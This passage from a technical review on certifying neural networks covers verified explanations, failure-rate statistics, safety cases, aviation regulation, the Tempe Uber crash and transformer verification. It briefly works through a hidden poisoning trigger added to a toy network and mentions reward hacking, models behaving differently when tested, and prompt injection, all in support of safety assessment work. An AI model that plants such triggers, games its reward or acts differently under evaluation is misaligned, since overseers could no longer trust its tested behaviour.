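where sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present and specificity the chance of ruling out one that is absent. A coin flip does equally well. The two-neuron example has a milder form of the problem within a single network. SHAP gives x2 an attribution of 0.125 at both p and (0.7, 0.25), although raising x2 lowers the margin at one and raises it at the other. The plain gradient has the right sign at both, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change.

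The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained networks might behave better than the constructed ones. To find out, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared each attribution with the effect of varying the input. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing on both questions. The plain gradient and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method tested was comparable to guessing. The researchers recommend stating the question precisely and answering it by running the model many times on altered inputs. This is a form of testing, and the classifier that fooled LIME could evade it too if the altered inputs looked unrealistic.

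*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions in which several inputs act together. It also proves that attributions to groups of inputs can succeed where those to single inputs fail.

### Explanations with a proof

A verifier can produce an explanation that is guaranteed to match the network. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the label, whatever values the other inputs take within their ranges. Removing any input from the set would break this guarantee. The procedure takes the inputs one by one, lets each vary, and checks whether the label is still certain. If it is, the input stays free; otherwise, its value becomes part of the explanation.

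For p with a radius of 0.2, suppose x2 varies first, from 0.15 to 0.55, while x1 stays at 0.6. The smallest margin is 0.15, so the label does not change and x2 can stay free. If x1 also varies, the input can reach (0.4, 0.55), which gets label B, so x1 has to stay fixed. The explanation is "x1 = 0.6", and unlike the attributions it is a theorem about this network. If the inputs could take any value from 0 to 1, both values would be necessary and the explanation would only repeat the input. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), explanations of complex models are meaningful only with such a limit on distance.

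The method in the survey closest to an abductive explanation is the anchor, a rule chosen so that inputs that satisfy it almost always get the same label. Anchors rest on statistical estimates, so they lack an abductive explanation's proof that every such input gets that label.

Computing these explanations is slow. *FAME* (2026) notes that the number of verifier runs grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and that running them in sequence makes them hard to parallelise. A handwritten digit with 784 pixels can need 784 proofs, which at 30 seconds each take about six and a half hours. *FAME* credits VeriX+ with the best trade-off so far between explanation size and computing time, and reduces the time further with graphics processors and incomplete verifiers. When an incomplete verifier returns "unknown" for an input, that input must stay in the explanation, so the explanation may be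 larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses abstraction and refinement, which starts with a simplified version of the problem and restores detail only where the proof requires it.

An explanation can be proved correct and still be uninformative. Within radius 0.1 of p, where every input gets label A, no value has to stay fixed, so the explanation is empty. For a photograph, the explanation may be a scatter of pixels that people would rate poorly, which would make it invalid under the survey's definition even though it is provably correct. A formal explanation is more useful for checking a specific suspicion. If the explanation of an X-ray diagnosis contains no pixel of the hospital's watermark, changing only the watermark, within the radius, cannot alter that diagnosis. This is a property in the verification sense, but it covers only that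 one X-ray.

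## Combining the evidence into a case for certification

A proof that a watermark cannot change the diagnosis of one X-ray covers only that X-ray, but an authority that approves a product does so for every scan, flight or journey the product will handle. Huang and colleagues discuss how to get from such proofs to approval only in their closing chapter.

### What the survey's formula asks for

Under the survey's formula, "Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation", a user can trust a system if an authority has certified it and people can explain any of its behaviour well. Both conditions have to hold, so a strong result on one cannot make up for a weak result on the other. None of the explanation methods in the previous section comes close to meeting the second condition.

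Explanation also continues for as long as people use the product, and the survey counts the user manual as part of that explanation. Huang and colleagues later add that trust is subjective and can rise and fall as a person works with a network. The formula therefore describes when a network deserves trust, which may differ from when people trust it.

The survey uses "certification" in its formula to mean an authority's decision, and a page later to mean a pair of techniques, verification and testing. The four kinds of evidence support much narrower claims than the authority needs. A proof covers one region of inputs, a failed attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, and an explanation describes one past decision. Whatever coverage a test set reaches, it supports a claim about other inputs only if the tester sampled it at random from the conditions of use.

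The survey excludes attacks from certification because their results give no clear evidence of assurance. The same objection applies to most of the testing tools it includes. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often failures will happen in use. DeepXplore and the fuzzers do debug testing. If they find no failures, nobody can calculate a failure rate from that result, because their test inputs don't occur in the same proportions as the inputs users would meet. An authority needs assessment testing, and the survey's testing chapter has no section on it.

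### The failure rate behind a 100-day claim

The survey's example of a high-level goal is that a system will operate correctly for the next 100 days with a probability of more than 99%. Suppose the system makes one decision a second, the decisions are independent, and each has the same chance p of being wrong. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the goal is

(1 − p)^8,640,000 > 0.99.

This requires p to be below about 1.2 in a billion.

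A tester with no other knowledge of the network has to run enough tests that a network with a failure probability per test above the limit, p, would probably have failed at least once. For 95% confidence, the number of tests, n, must satisfy (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05. This takes about 2.6 billion tests without a failure, or 82 years at one test a second. If one test fails, the total required rises to about 4.1 billion.

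The calculation depends on several assumptions, and real systems break most of them.

The first assumption to fail is that the network's decisions are independent. Successive camera frames are nearly identical, so a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss her in the next. If failures come in runs of ten, there are a tenth as many independent decisions and the allowed failure rate for each is ten times higher, so the tester still needs 82 years of driving. Counting every frame as an independent test would overstate the evidence, because a camera that takes 30 frames a second collects 2.6 billion of them in under three years, and those frames provide only three years of evidence.

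The network and its surroundings must also stay the same. Retraining the network resets the count to zero, and a record from dry roads does not apply to snowy ones. The tests must match the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use.

Someone must also recognise every failure. A network that only just misses the target would fail about three times in 2.6 billion tests. If the people checking the answers make one mistake per million answers, they would make about 2,600 mistakes, and the three real failures would be hard to find among them.

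The last assumption, that every wrong decision is a system failure, is too strict. A car can miss one frame without crashing, and many critical systems have a backup. If two independent channels each fail once in 29,000 decisions, and the system fails only when both do, the pair meets the target. Testing each channel to 95% confidence takes about a day. But both channels tend to fail on the same hard inputs. If one input in 10 million makes both fail, the pair fails at least 86 times too often. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, treat how to divide a target between dependent channels as an open problem.

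### Bayesian reliability from operational data

Zhao and colleagues, who include the survey's first author, try to shorten the testing by drawing on what assessors already know. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is below this value", and assumes the worst about everything the statement leaves open. Ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors can defend one.

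In the simplest case, assessors have a confidence θ that the network never fails in its conditions of use. After n decisions without a failure, the chance that the next t also succeed is at least the smallest value, over all failure rates q, of

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n+t)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n].

The bottom line is the probability of passing n decisions, and the top line is the probability of passing n + t. For the 100-day goal, the failure-free record has to be this long:

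| Prior confidence that the network never fails | Record needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7.4 years |
| 90% | 342 days |
| 99% | None |

In the 90% case, the worst possibility is a network that fails about once a year. Such a network has a 40% chance of getting through the 342 days without failing, and then a 23% chance of failing in the next 100.

The saving over 82 years is large, but it comes from the prior, and at 99% it comes entirely from the prior. A weaker prior hardly helps. A network that fails once in a million decisions would fail about nine times in 100 days, so confidence that the rate is below one in a million is almost no evidence that the network meets the goal. The assessors must already have reason to believe that the network is close to perfect.

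Zhao and colleagues look for that reason in how the network was made. They split its error rate into three parts:

- The Bayes error, which even the best possible classifier would make because some inputs have no agreed label.
- The approximation error, which is how much worse the best network of the chosen design is than that classifier.
- The estimation error, which is how much worse the trained network is than the best of its design.

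If a network is wrong 5% of the time, the best network of its design 3% and the best possible classifier 1%, the network's error splits into 1% that no classifier could avoid, 2% due to the design and 2% due to falling short of the best network of that design. Zhao and colleagues think developers could gain some confidence that the last two parts are zero, and cite research on training that reaches a global optimum. But that optimum is for the training data, and the network with shuffled labels in the previous section shows that a good fit to the training data can mean little. Zhao and colleagues accept that nobody has a rigorous way to turn most development work into a number, and that expert judgement seems unavoidable.

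The only source of prior knowledge they work through is a verifier. If every input is equally likely, and proofs of local robustness around correctly labelled inputs cover all but a share ε of the input space, the error rate is at most ε. (Their text calls this a lower bound, but their formula correctly gives an upper bound.) In the two-neuron example, if the input space is cut into 25 equal squares, the line where the label changes crosses 8 of them. No verifier can prove a single label for those squares, so ε is 32%. With 100 squares, the line crosses 10, and ε is 10%. Making the squares ten times narrower cuts ε about tenfold, and ε has to reach a billionth.

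The method makes almost no progress on images if every input is equally likely, because a region of radius 0.1 around a 784-pixel image covers at most one part in 10^548 of the possible images. Real images occupy a tiny part of that space, but using this fact requires knowing which part. The bound also assumes that the verifier has no bugs and that the correct label is constant within each region. Zhao and colleagues reduce θ to allow for doubts about these assumptions, but they do not say by how much.

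Their most practical suggestion is that an operator can deploy a system under restrictions, bear the risk, and relax the restrictions as its failure-free record grows.

### Statistical certificates

Dong and colleagues, in a later project of the same group, accept that adversarial examples exist and estimate how common they are. For each part of the input space, they estimate the proportion of inputs that the network gets wrong and weight it by how often that part occurs in use. This gives a probability of misclassification per random input, which suits random faults better than deliberate attacks. They tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

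Levy and Perl, whose sampling tool RoMA appeared in the verification section, propose that the authority first publish the acceptable failure probability, δ, and that the developer then test against it. The authority can divide δ among causes. For an emergency braking camera with a limit of one failure in a billion, heat noise might be allowed a rate of 0.4 billionths because it is always present. Glare, present a tenth of the time, could be allowed 4 billionths while it lasts, and a scratched lens, present 1% of the time, could be allowed 20 billionths. Weighted by how often each cause is present, the three rates add up to one billionth.

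Separating the two stages is useful because engineering can't determine how much risk a society should accept. The second stage has serious problems, though. Levy and Perl take the upper bound from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. They note that developers can calculate the sample size in advance but don't give the figure. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, it is about 2.3 billion billion images, which would take 73 years to test at a billion images a second. Failure-free testing needs only about 4.6 billion. Levy and Perl concede that Hoeffding's bounds are conservative.

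The units also differ, because their limit is per hour of operation and their tool measures a probability per altered image. At one decision a second, a limit of one in a billion per hour is about 2.8 in 10 trillion per decision. The tool also samples only images that the network classifies correctly, so a network that missed one pedestrian in twenty on unaltered images could still earn the certificate. The braking example includes no measurements, so nobody has yet shown that a real system could pass.

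### Safety cases that combine arguments

No single method can certify a network, so engineers combine several in a safety case. Zhao and colleagues present theirs as a diagram in goal structuring notation. A strategy breaks the claim at the top into smaller claims until each one is supported by a piece of evidence. The diagram also records the context and assumptions, so critics can see what to challenge.

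A safety case for a pedestrian-detection camera might claim that the car stops in time on city streets in daylight. One branch would use operational tests to put an upper bound on how often the network misses a person for more than half a second. Another would use proofs to show that small sensor noise doesn't change the label, and would state the noise radius, the verifier's version and the smallest margin. The case would include the results of adaptive attacks as counter-evidence. A further branch would cover monitoring, because every other branch assumes that the car is on city streets in daylight.

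Dong and colleagues use a hazard study to list what could go wrong, then a fault tree to trace an accident back to the combinations of faults that cause it. For example, if an authority accepts one missed pedestrian in 10 million and the radar misses one in 1,000, the camera can be allowed to miss one in 10,000, provided that the two fail independently. To set the acceptable level of risk, Dong and colleagues suggest that the new system should be at least as good overall as a human or a conventional system.

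Extra arguments add less than they seem to when they share an assumption. Suppose two arguments each have a 5% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. If both rely on the same list of operating conditions, and there is a 4% chance that the list is badly incomplete, the chance that both are wrong is at least 4%, and adding more arguments that rely on the list can't reduce it below that. An assessor should check which assumptions appear in more than one argument.

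Tambon and colleagues found that researchers mostly study robustness, uncertainty, explanation and the other pillars separately, which makes the evidence hard to combine. Someone building a safety case needs to know, for example, whether training for robustness makes the confidence estimates worse, but papers on one pillar rarely report its effects on another. Tambon and colleagues also reported that no certification method for machine learning existed in 2021, which is consistent with this separation.

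The Overarching Properties of the US Federal Aviation Administration are one attempt at a more general test. A system must have the right specification (intent), meet it under foreseeable conditions (correctness), and contain nothing beyond the specification that affects safety unacceptably (acceptability). Acceptability is hard to show for a network, because nobody can identify which weights the specification doesn't require. The scheme has no checklist, and in 2021 it did not seem to have been widely adopted.

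### What official documents accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out its expectations most fully. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that its framework has four themes: AI assurance, transparency, human oversight, and ethics. AI assurance covers requirements, verification, robustness testing, data quality and monitoring in service, all clearly linked to the aircraft's safety assessment. The framework is much broader than the survey's formula, which does not treat data or human operators separately. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

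Under EASA's principle for AI-based tools, a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By the same reasoning, a verifier should be easier to accept if a second program checks its proofs than if it only outputs "holds" for a property.

In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications that would apply the EU AI Act's requirements in aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March, that EASA has yet to publish its replies, and that a second proposal will adapt the rules to each area of aviation. Separately, EASA has consulted on a third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that act with little or no human intervention.

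Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Levy and Perl point out that the Act doesn't specify what form the evidence must take. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, later than Levy and Perl expected in April 2026.

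The last three documents on the list are technical. SAE ARP6983 (EUROCAE ED-324) is a joint American and European process standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods for neural networks.

| Document | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Assurance of data, training and model; explanations that suit the user; workable human oversight | Issue 2 current since March 2024; third issue proposed June 2026 |
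| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness | Proposal, replies to comments awaited |
| SAE ARP6983 / ED-324 | A development process that supports approval | Draft in early 2025 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A safety argument covering data, design and use | Available since December 2024, not yet a full standard |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal proofs of robustness properties | International standard since 2023 |
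| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Documented accuracy and robustness, in no fixed form | Law since August 2024; high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 |

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the closest official counterpart to the survey's verification chapter. It describes how to use formal methods, but a network can't pass or fail it, because the developer chooses the property and the radius. Neither the AI Act nor EASA's September paper sets a failure rate for a network. For now, an applicant has to propose a rate, defend it in the safety case, and persuade the authority to accept both the rate and the safety case.

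## Checking for dangers the surveys leave out

A safety case covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and engineers who start from a survey will tend to think of the dangers in that survey. Huang and colleagues leave several dangers to their closing chapter on future challenges, give others a sentence or a paragraph, and omit some. A proof of local robustness, the property they discuss most, protects against none of these dangers, for reasons that differ for each.

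### Dangers left for future work

A network in use can receive inputs that are far from its training data. Huang and colleagues are most concerned about those that the network still labels with high probability. A robustness proof normally covers only a small region around an example that someone has labelled, so it does not cover these inputs.

Proving robustness around the unfamiliar input doesn't help. In the surprise coverage example, the two training inputs are p, with label A, and (0.3, 0.5), with label B. The input (1, 0) is far from both, yet the network labels it A with a margin of 0.5, compared with 0.35 at p. The label also stays the same within a radius of 0.5, more than four times the radius of 0.117 at p.

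Huang and colleagues suggest monitoring a network while it runs, for instance by watching its activation pattern (which neurons are active). In the example, both training inputs activate only the first neuron. A monitor that raised an alarm at any new pattern would catch (1, 0), where both neurons are active, but it would also raise an alarm at (0.7, 0.25), which is close to p and gets the same label. It would miss (0.95, 0.95), which is far from both training inputs but also activates only the first neuron.

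Tambon and colleagues treat this problem more fully in their pillar on uncertainty, where the aim is for a backup to take over when the model doesn't recognise an input. The methods estimate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

A robustness proof also covers only one decision, but a driving system makes a long sequence of them, and each affects the next input. Suppose a lane-keeping network makes ten decisions a second and moves the car one centimetre too far left each time. Every decision could pass a robustness check, because sensor noise may never change the output, but the car would be a metre out of position after ten seconds. Huang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning requires analysis of whole sequences. They found a few attacks on networks trained this way, based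 on the idea behind FGSM, and less work on verifying, testing or explaining them. Tambon and colleagues' safe reinforcement learning pillar includes ways to exclude hazardous actions and to prove guarantees for learned controllers.

A proof about the network's labels also doesn't cover what the machine's planning software does with them. Huang and colleagues suggest assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers prove that one component works under an assumption about another, then prove that the other meets the assumption. For example, they might prove that the planner always brakes in time if the camera network never misses a person for more than three frames in a row. They then have to prove that the network meets this condition, which is much harder than proving local robustness because it concerns every possible sequence of images of people.

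The last postponed subject is the human user. Huang and colleagues describe certification and explanation as ways to raise people's confidence in a network, and they note that few researchers have asked how users could make the network more trustworthy. In discussing users, they don't consider that confidence can be too high. A robustness proof can't show whether a person will notice when the network fails, and a long run of correct decisions gives that person less reason to watch.

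### Dangers with little or no coverage

Training reduces a loss that someone chose, and the choice can be wrong. Huang and colleagues mention, citing a 2018 article by Lipton, that people ask for explanations when the training objective doesn't match real-world consequences. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 camera frames contain a pedestrian and the loss counts every mistake equally. A network that never reports a pedestrian is right on 99% of frames, and its label stays the same however much the input is perturbed.

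A network can also learn the wrong thing from a well-chosen objective. If all the X-rays of sick patients in the training data carry one hospital's watermark, the network may learn to detect the watermark. Small pixel changes don't remove a bold watermark, so this network may be easier to prove robust than one that looks for faint signs of disease. A system that acts can learn a wrong goal in the same way. A delivery robot trained only in buildings where the lift is at the end of the corridor may learn to go to the end of the corridor. It will then reliably go there in buildings where the lift is somewhere else. Tambon and colleagues note more generally that an algorithm "can work as it was trained to but not as we intended to". Models that behave differently when tested are a harder case, which mainly concerns language models.

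Huang and colleagues have one paragraph on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data. In the version they describe, the attacker can add a number equal to a fixed share of the genuine examples, so with a 1% share and a million genuine examples, the attacker can add 10,000 harmful ones. The paragraph doesn't mention hidden triggers, patterns that make a poisoned network give the attacker's chosen label while it behaves normally on other inputs.

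Suppose a poisoned version of the two-neuron example adds 20·ReLU(x2 − 0.9) to score B. The extra neuron is off whenever x2 is at most 0.9, so every proof around p still holds with the same margin. But any input with x2 of 0.95 or more now gets label B. Neuron coverage could reveal the extra neuron, because no ordinary test activates it. A real trigger is harder to spot if it works through many neurons that ordinary inputs also activate.

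The surveys barely cover fairness, though Huang and colleagues cite one paper on generating tests for discrimination. Checks of local robustness can miss unfairness because they compare an input only with its near neighbours, while fairness compares people who may differ a great deal. A lender's network could reject 60% of one group and 30% of another even if every decision were stable under small changes. Even two applicants who differ only in sex would fall outside any small radius if the network reads sex as 0 or 1, because switching between them is the largest possible change in that input.

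Someone may be able to use a network to learn private information about the people in its training data, such as whether a particular patient's scan was included. Networks are often unusually confident about the examples they trained on, so their confidence scores can be a clue even when their labels are stable.

In deliberate misuse, the network does exactly what its user wants. Robustness can make the misuse more harmful. For example, people can't evade a robust face recogniser by slightly changing their appearance.

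Among the other surveys, Zhang and colleagues' covers fairness and privacy, and Urban and Miné's covers the stages that poisoning exploits. Tambon and colleagues exclude security and privacy because they see these as problems for all systems, but their selection criteria list data privacy among the qualities a relevant technique may improve.

Tambon and colleagues exclude hardware too, because the learning system is not necessarily the root cause of a hardware error. But a proof about a network assumes that the device stores the right weights. If a fault changes one weight in the two-neuron example from 2 to −2, the label of p itself changes to B. Zhang and Li's review covers tolerance of such faults.

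### The crash in Tempe

Huang and colleagues cite the Uber crash in their opening paragraph, and it is a fair test of their methods. Their May 2020 revision still relies on a May 2018 magazine article about the crash, although the NTSB had adopted its final report in November 2019.

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system, which was driving at about 45 mph on a lit road at night. Elaine Herzberg, whom Fortune (2019) names, was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of her from then on:

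| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
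| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement partly from its label. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay still. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new object.

It also had no built-in expectation that people might cross outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept labelling that person a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one. Fortune's report that Uber hadn't programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers is therefore slightly too strong.

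The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and not to alert the operator when the wait began. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

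The police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g. At that rate it needed about 21 metres to stop, and it had about 22 when the software detected the emergency. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

Volvo's emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

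The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash, and it rarely reviewed its video recordings of them. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

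### What the four methods would have caught

The table assumes that the classifier was a neural network.

| Cause | Could verification, testing, attacks or explanation have caught it? |
|---|---|
| The software never labelled her a pedestrian and kept changing the label | Possibly, through tests of people crossing at night away from crosswalks |
| It discarded her earlier positions when the label changed | No, this was a rule outside the classifier |
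| It didn't expect people to cross outside crosswalks | Only if a tester had listed such crossings |
| It delayed braking and wouldn't brake hard just to soften a crash | No, it behaved as designed |
| Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking | No |
| The operator was watching a video, and Uber rarely checked | No |

Verification would have done little to address even the first cause. A proof of local robustness covers small changes to one sensor reading, but she was moving and the car was approaching, so successive readings probably differed by much more. A stable label might not have saved her either. When the label stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, the software usually predicted that she would travel along the next lane, so a proof that the label couldn't change might only have guaranteed the wrong prediction. Attacks test small changes to inputs that the network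 already labels correctly, so they share this weakness.

Testing had a better chance of catching this danger, because a list of operating conditions could have included the scene. But the scene combines a pedestrian, a bicycle pushed by hand, darkness and the absence of a crosswalk, and a test plan that covers every pair of conditions doesn't have to include all four together. Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, there and elsewhere. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's training prepared operators for this.

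An explanation method might have shown which sensor data led the car to classify her as a bicycle, an understandable mistake because she was pushing one. But the investigators could trace the sequence of events without one, using the car's recorded data and Uber's description of the car's design. For an accident investigator, a log of labels, predicted paths and braking decisions is more useful than a ranking of inputs by influence.

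Checking for the other software causes requires simulating the whole car, which Huang and colleagues leave to future work. Uber later simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. That version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber produced this result itself, for a scene its engineers already knew about.

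### Two broader lists of dangers

Other researchers had drawn up broader lists. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates five problems with a cleaning robot:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: it disables its own vision so that it finds no mess.
- Scalable oversight: its owner can't check every decision it makes.
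- Safe exploration: while learning, it tries a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

Huang and colleagues cite this paper only on distributional shift. They barely discuss badly chosen objectives, which cause side effects and reward hacking. The oversight problem also undermines their definition of an error, which relies on a person to judge any input. Amodei and colleagues leave out privacy, fairness, security and abuse, which they describe as related problems that others were studying.

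*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sorts problems under four headings. Robustness covers attacks and rare, extreme events. Monitoring covers unfamiliar inputs, trustworthy confidence estimates and hidden triggers. Alignment covers objectives that are hard to specify and how systems exploit imperfect substitutes for them. Systemic safety covers the setting in which people use AI, including cyber-defence and institutional decision-making. Most of the methods that Huang and colleagues review for proving, testing and defending networks belong under robustness. Their closing chapter briefly discusses monitoring, but they don't cover the other two headings in any depth.

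The two lists are more useful to an assessor for finding dangers than methods, since both mainly describe research still to be done. Neither has a heading for an operator who stops watching the road, which was the probable cause of the crash in Tempe.

### When the omissions are justified

A defender of the survey could reply that someone who verifies one component isn't responsible for every danger in the system. This is a good reply when the component is small and has written requirements, as with the ACAS Xu networks, whose properties aren't tied to single examples.

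A proof can then cover some of the omitted dangers. Suppose the two-neuron network must give label A to every input with x1 of at least 0.8. The original network does so with a smallest margin of 0.1. The poisoned version fails at (0.8, 0.95), so a complete verifier would expose the trigger even if nobody suspected poisoning. A badly chosen training objective also matters less, because the verifier checks the network directly against the requirement. Fairness and privacy are hardly a concern, because the inputs describe aircraft, not people.

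This protection covers only what the written properties specify. The ten ACAS Xu properties leave parts of the input space uncovered, so proving them would not rule out a trigger there. Something outside the network also has to reject readings beyond the proved ranges. Even then, two of the postponed dangers remain, because each property concerns a single moment and a pilot may still have to act on the advice.

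The reply is much weaker for a pedestrian camera, because nobody can write its main requirement in terms of pixels. Leaving a danger out of the proof is then reasonable only if someone else is dealing with it. Uber's software relied on the operator to brake in an emergency, but Uber rarely checked that its operators were watching the road. An assessor who accepts a narrow proof should ask which person or component handles each danger it leaves out, and what evidence there is that they do.

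## Applying the same methods to large language models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes a text and scores every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program running it picks one token, usually at random with odds set by the scores, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) examines how many of the earlier methods would work on such networks. It cites more than 370 works, and its lead author, Xiaowei Huang, also led the earlier survey.

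### What the 2023 survey keeps and what it drops

The 2023 survey still organises its material around checking a system against requirements. It merges attacks and testing under one heading, "falsification and evaluation", keeps a separate heading for verification, and adds headings for runtime monitoring and regulation. Explanation gets only a short passage near the end, although Huang's 2022 talk *Towards Certification of Deep Learning* had still presented trustworthiness as certification plus explanation.

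The survey also fills some gaps in its predecessor by covering hidden triggers, leaks of private data and bias. It adds problems specific to language models, such as invented facts and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is supposed to treat as data.

Huang's group judges that methods that need the network's weights "will not work well in practice", because LLMs commonly have more than 10 billion of them. They recommend black-box methods, which only run the model and look at its outputs. They add that most methods assume the same input always gives the same output, which is false when a program picks tokens at random. They suggest replacing proofs with a monitor that checks each input or output during use. But they found no monitors for faulty reasoning or faulty code, and they warn that a model can be confident and wrong.

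They also reported a "conspicuous absence" of research on verifying LLMs. That was fair in 2023, but researchers have since certified properties of a small LLM using its weights.

### What has been proved about transformers

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, which rely on an operation called attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score for how much the first should draw on the second. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so scores of 2 and 1 become 0.73 and 0.27. The output is the weighted average of the tokens' values.

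A ReLU network only multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights, but attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that this product, not the softmax, makes attention hard to verify. Finding the worst case for one attention head (one copy of the operation) is NP-hard even with two tokens, but an efficient algorithm finds it exactly if the query is fixed.

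Most verifiers bound the product of a query number q and a key number k with flat planes above and below it. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then q·k is at most q and also at most k. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.2 the product is 0.18, so k is a much closer upper limit than q. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, mix the two planes and search for the best proportions. On sentiment classifiers with six layers, this proved robustness radii up to 3.6 times larger than an earlier method did. However, only one word could vary, and on one dataset each problem took about 16 minutes, compared with 11 seconds for the earlier method.

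The largest model in this group of results is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, let every token's numbers vary at once and compared the share of cases they could certify with the share in which attacks failed:

| Model | Property | Radius | Certified | Attacks failed | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Same sentiment label | 0.002 | 95% | 98% | 0.7 seconds |
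| GPT-2 small (124 million weights) | Same next token, among the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90% | 90% | 18 seconds |
| GPT-2 small | One head in layer 2 attends most to the same token | 0.001 | 48% | 78% | 22 seconds |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million weights) | Same, for layer 2 of this model | 0.0005 | 41% | 91% | 45 minutes |

The 90% figure excludes about 50,000 other tokens the model could choose. Including them reduces it to 40%, or 20 of 50 inputs. The layer-2 tests used inputs of only eight tokens.

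The results for whole models are not proofs in the strict sense. The method replaces most of the network with a linear approximation and has to bound the error. A proved bound exists, but the reported figures use the largest error found in samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Zhang, Huang and colleagues call their results sound. Attacks on 450 cases found no counterexample, which is good evidence for the estimate, but sampling can always miss a larger error.

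Ataei raises a different problem. Existing verifiers for attention have no proved limit on how loose their bounds are, so when one fails to verify a model, nobody can tell whether the model is fragile or the bounds are too loose. Ataei's own bounds have a proved limit on their error, and on every head of GPT-2 small they were tighter than CROWN's, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. However, they cover one head at a time, not the whole model.

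Theory about larger models exists only for simplified versions of them. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) proves that, for transformers whose attention omits the softmax, the shift in task a model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, so quadrupling the capacity doubles the tolerable shift. Experiments on 21 real models agreed with this trend only qualitatively.

### The distance between two sentences

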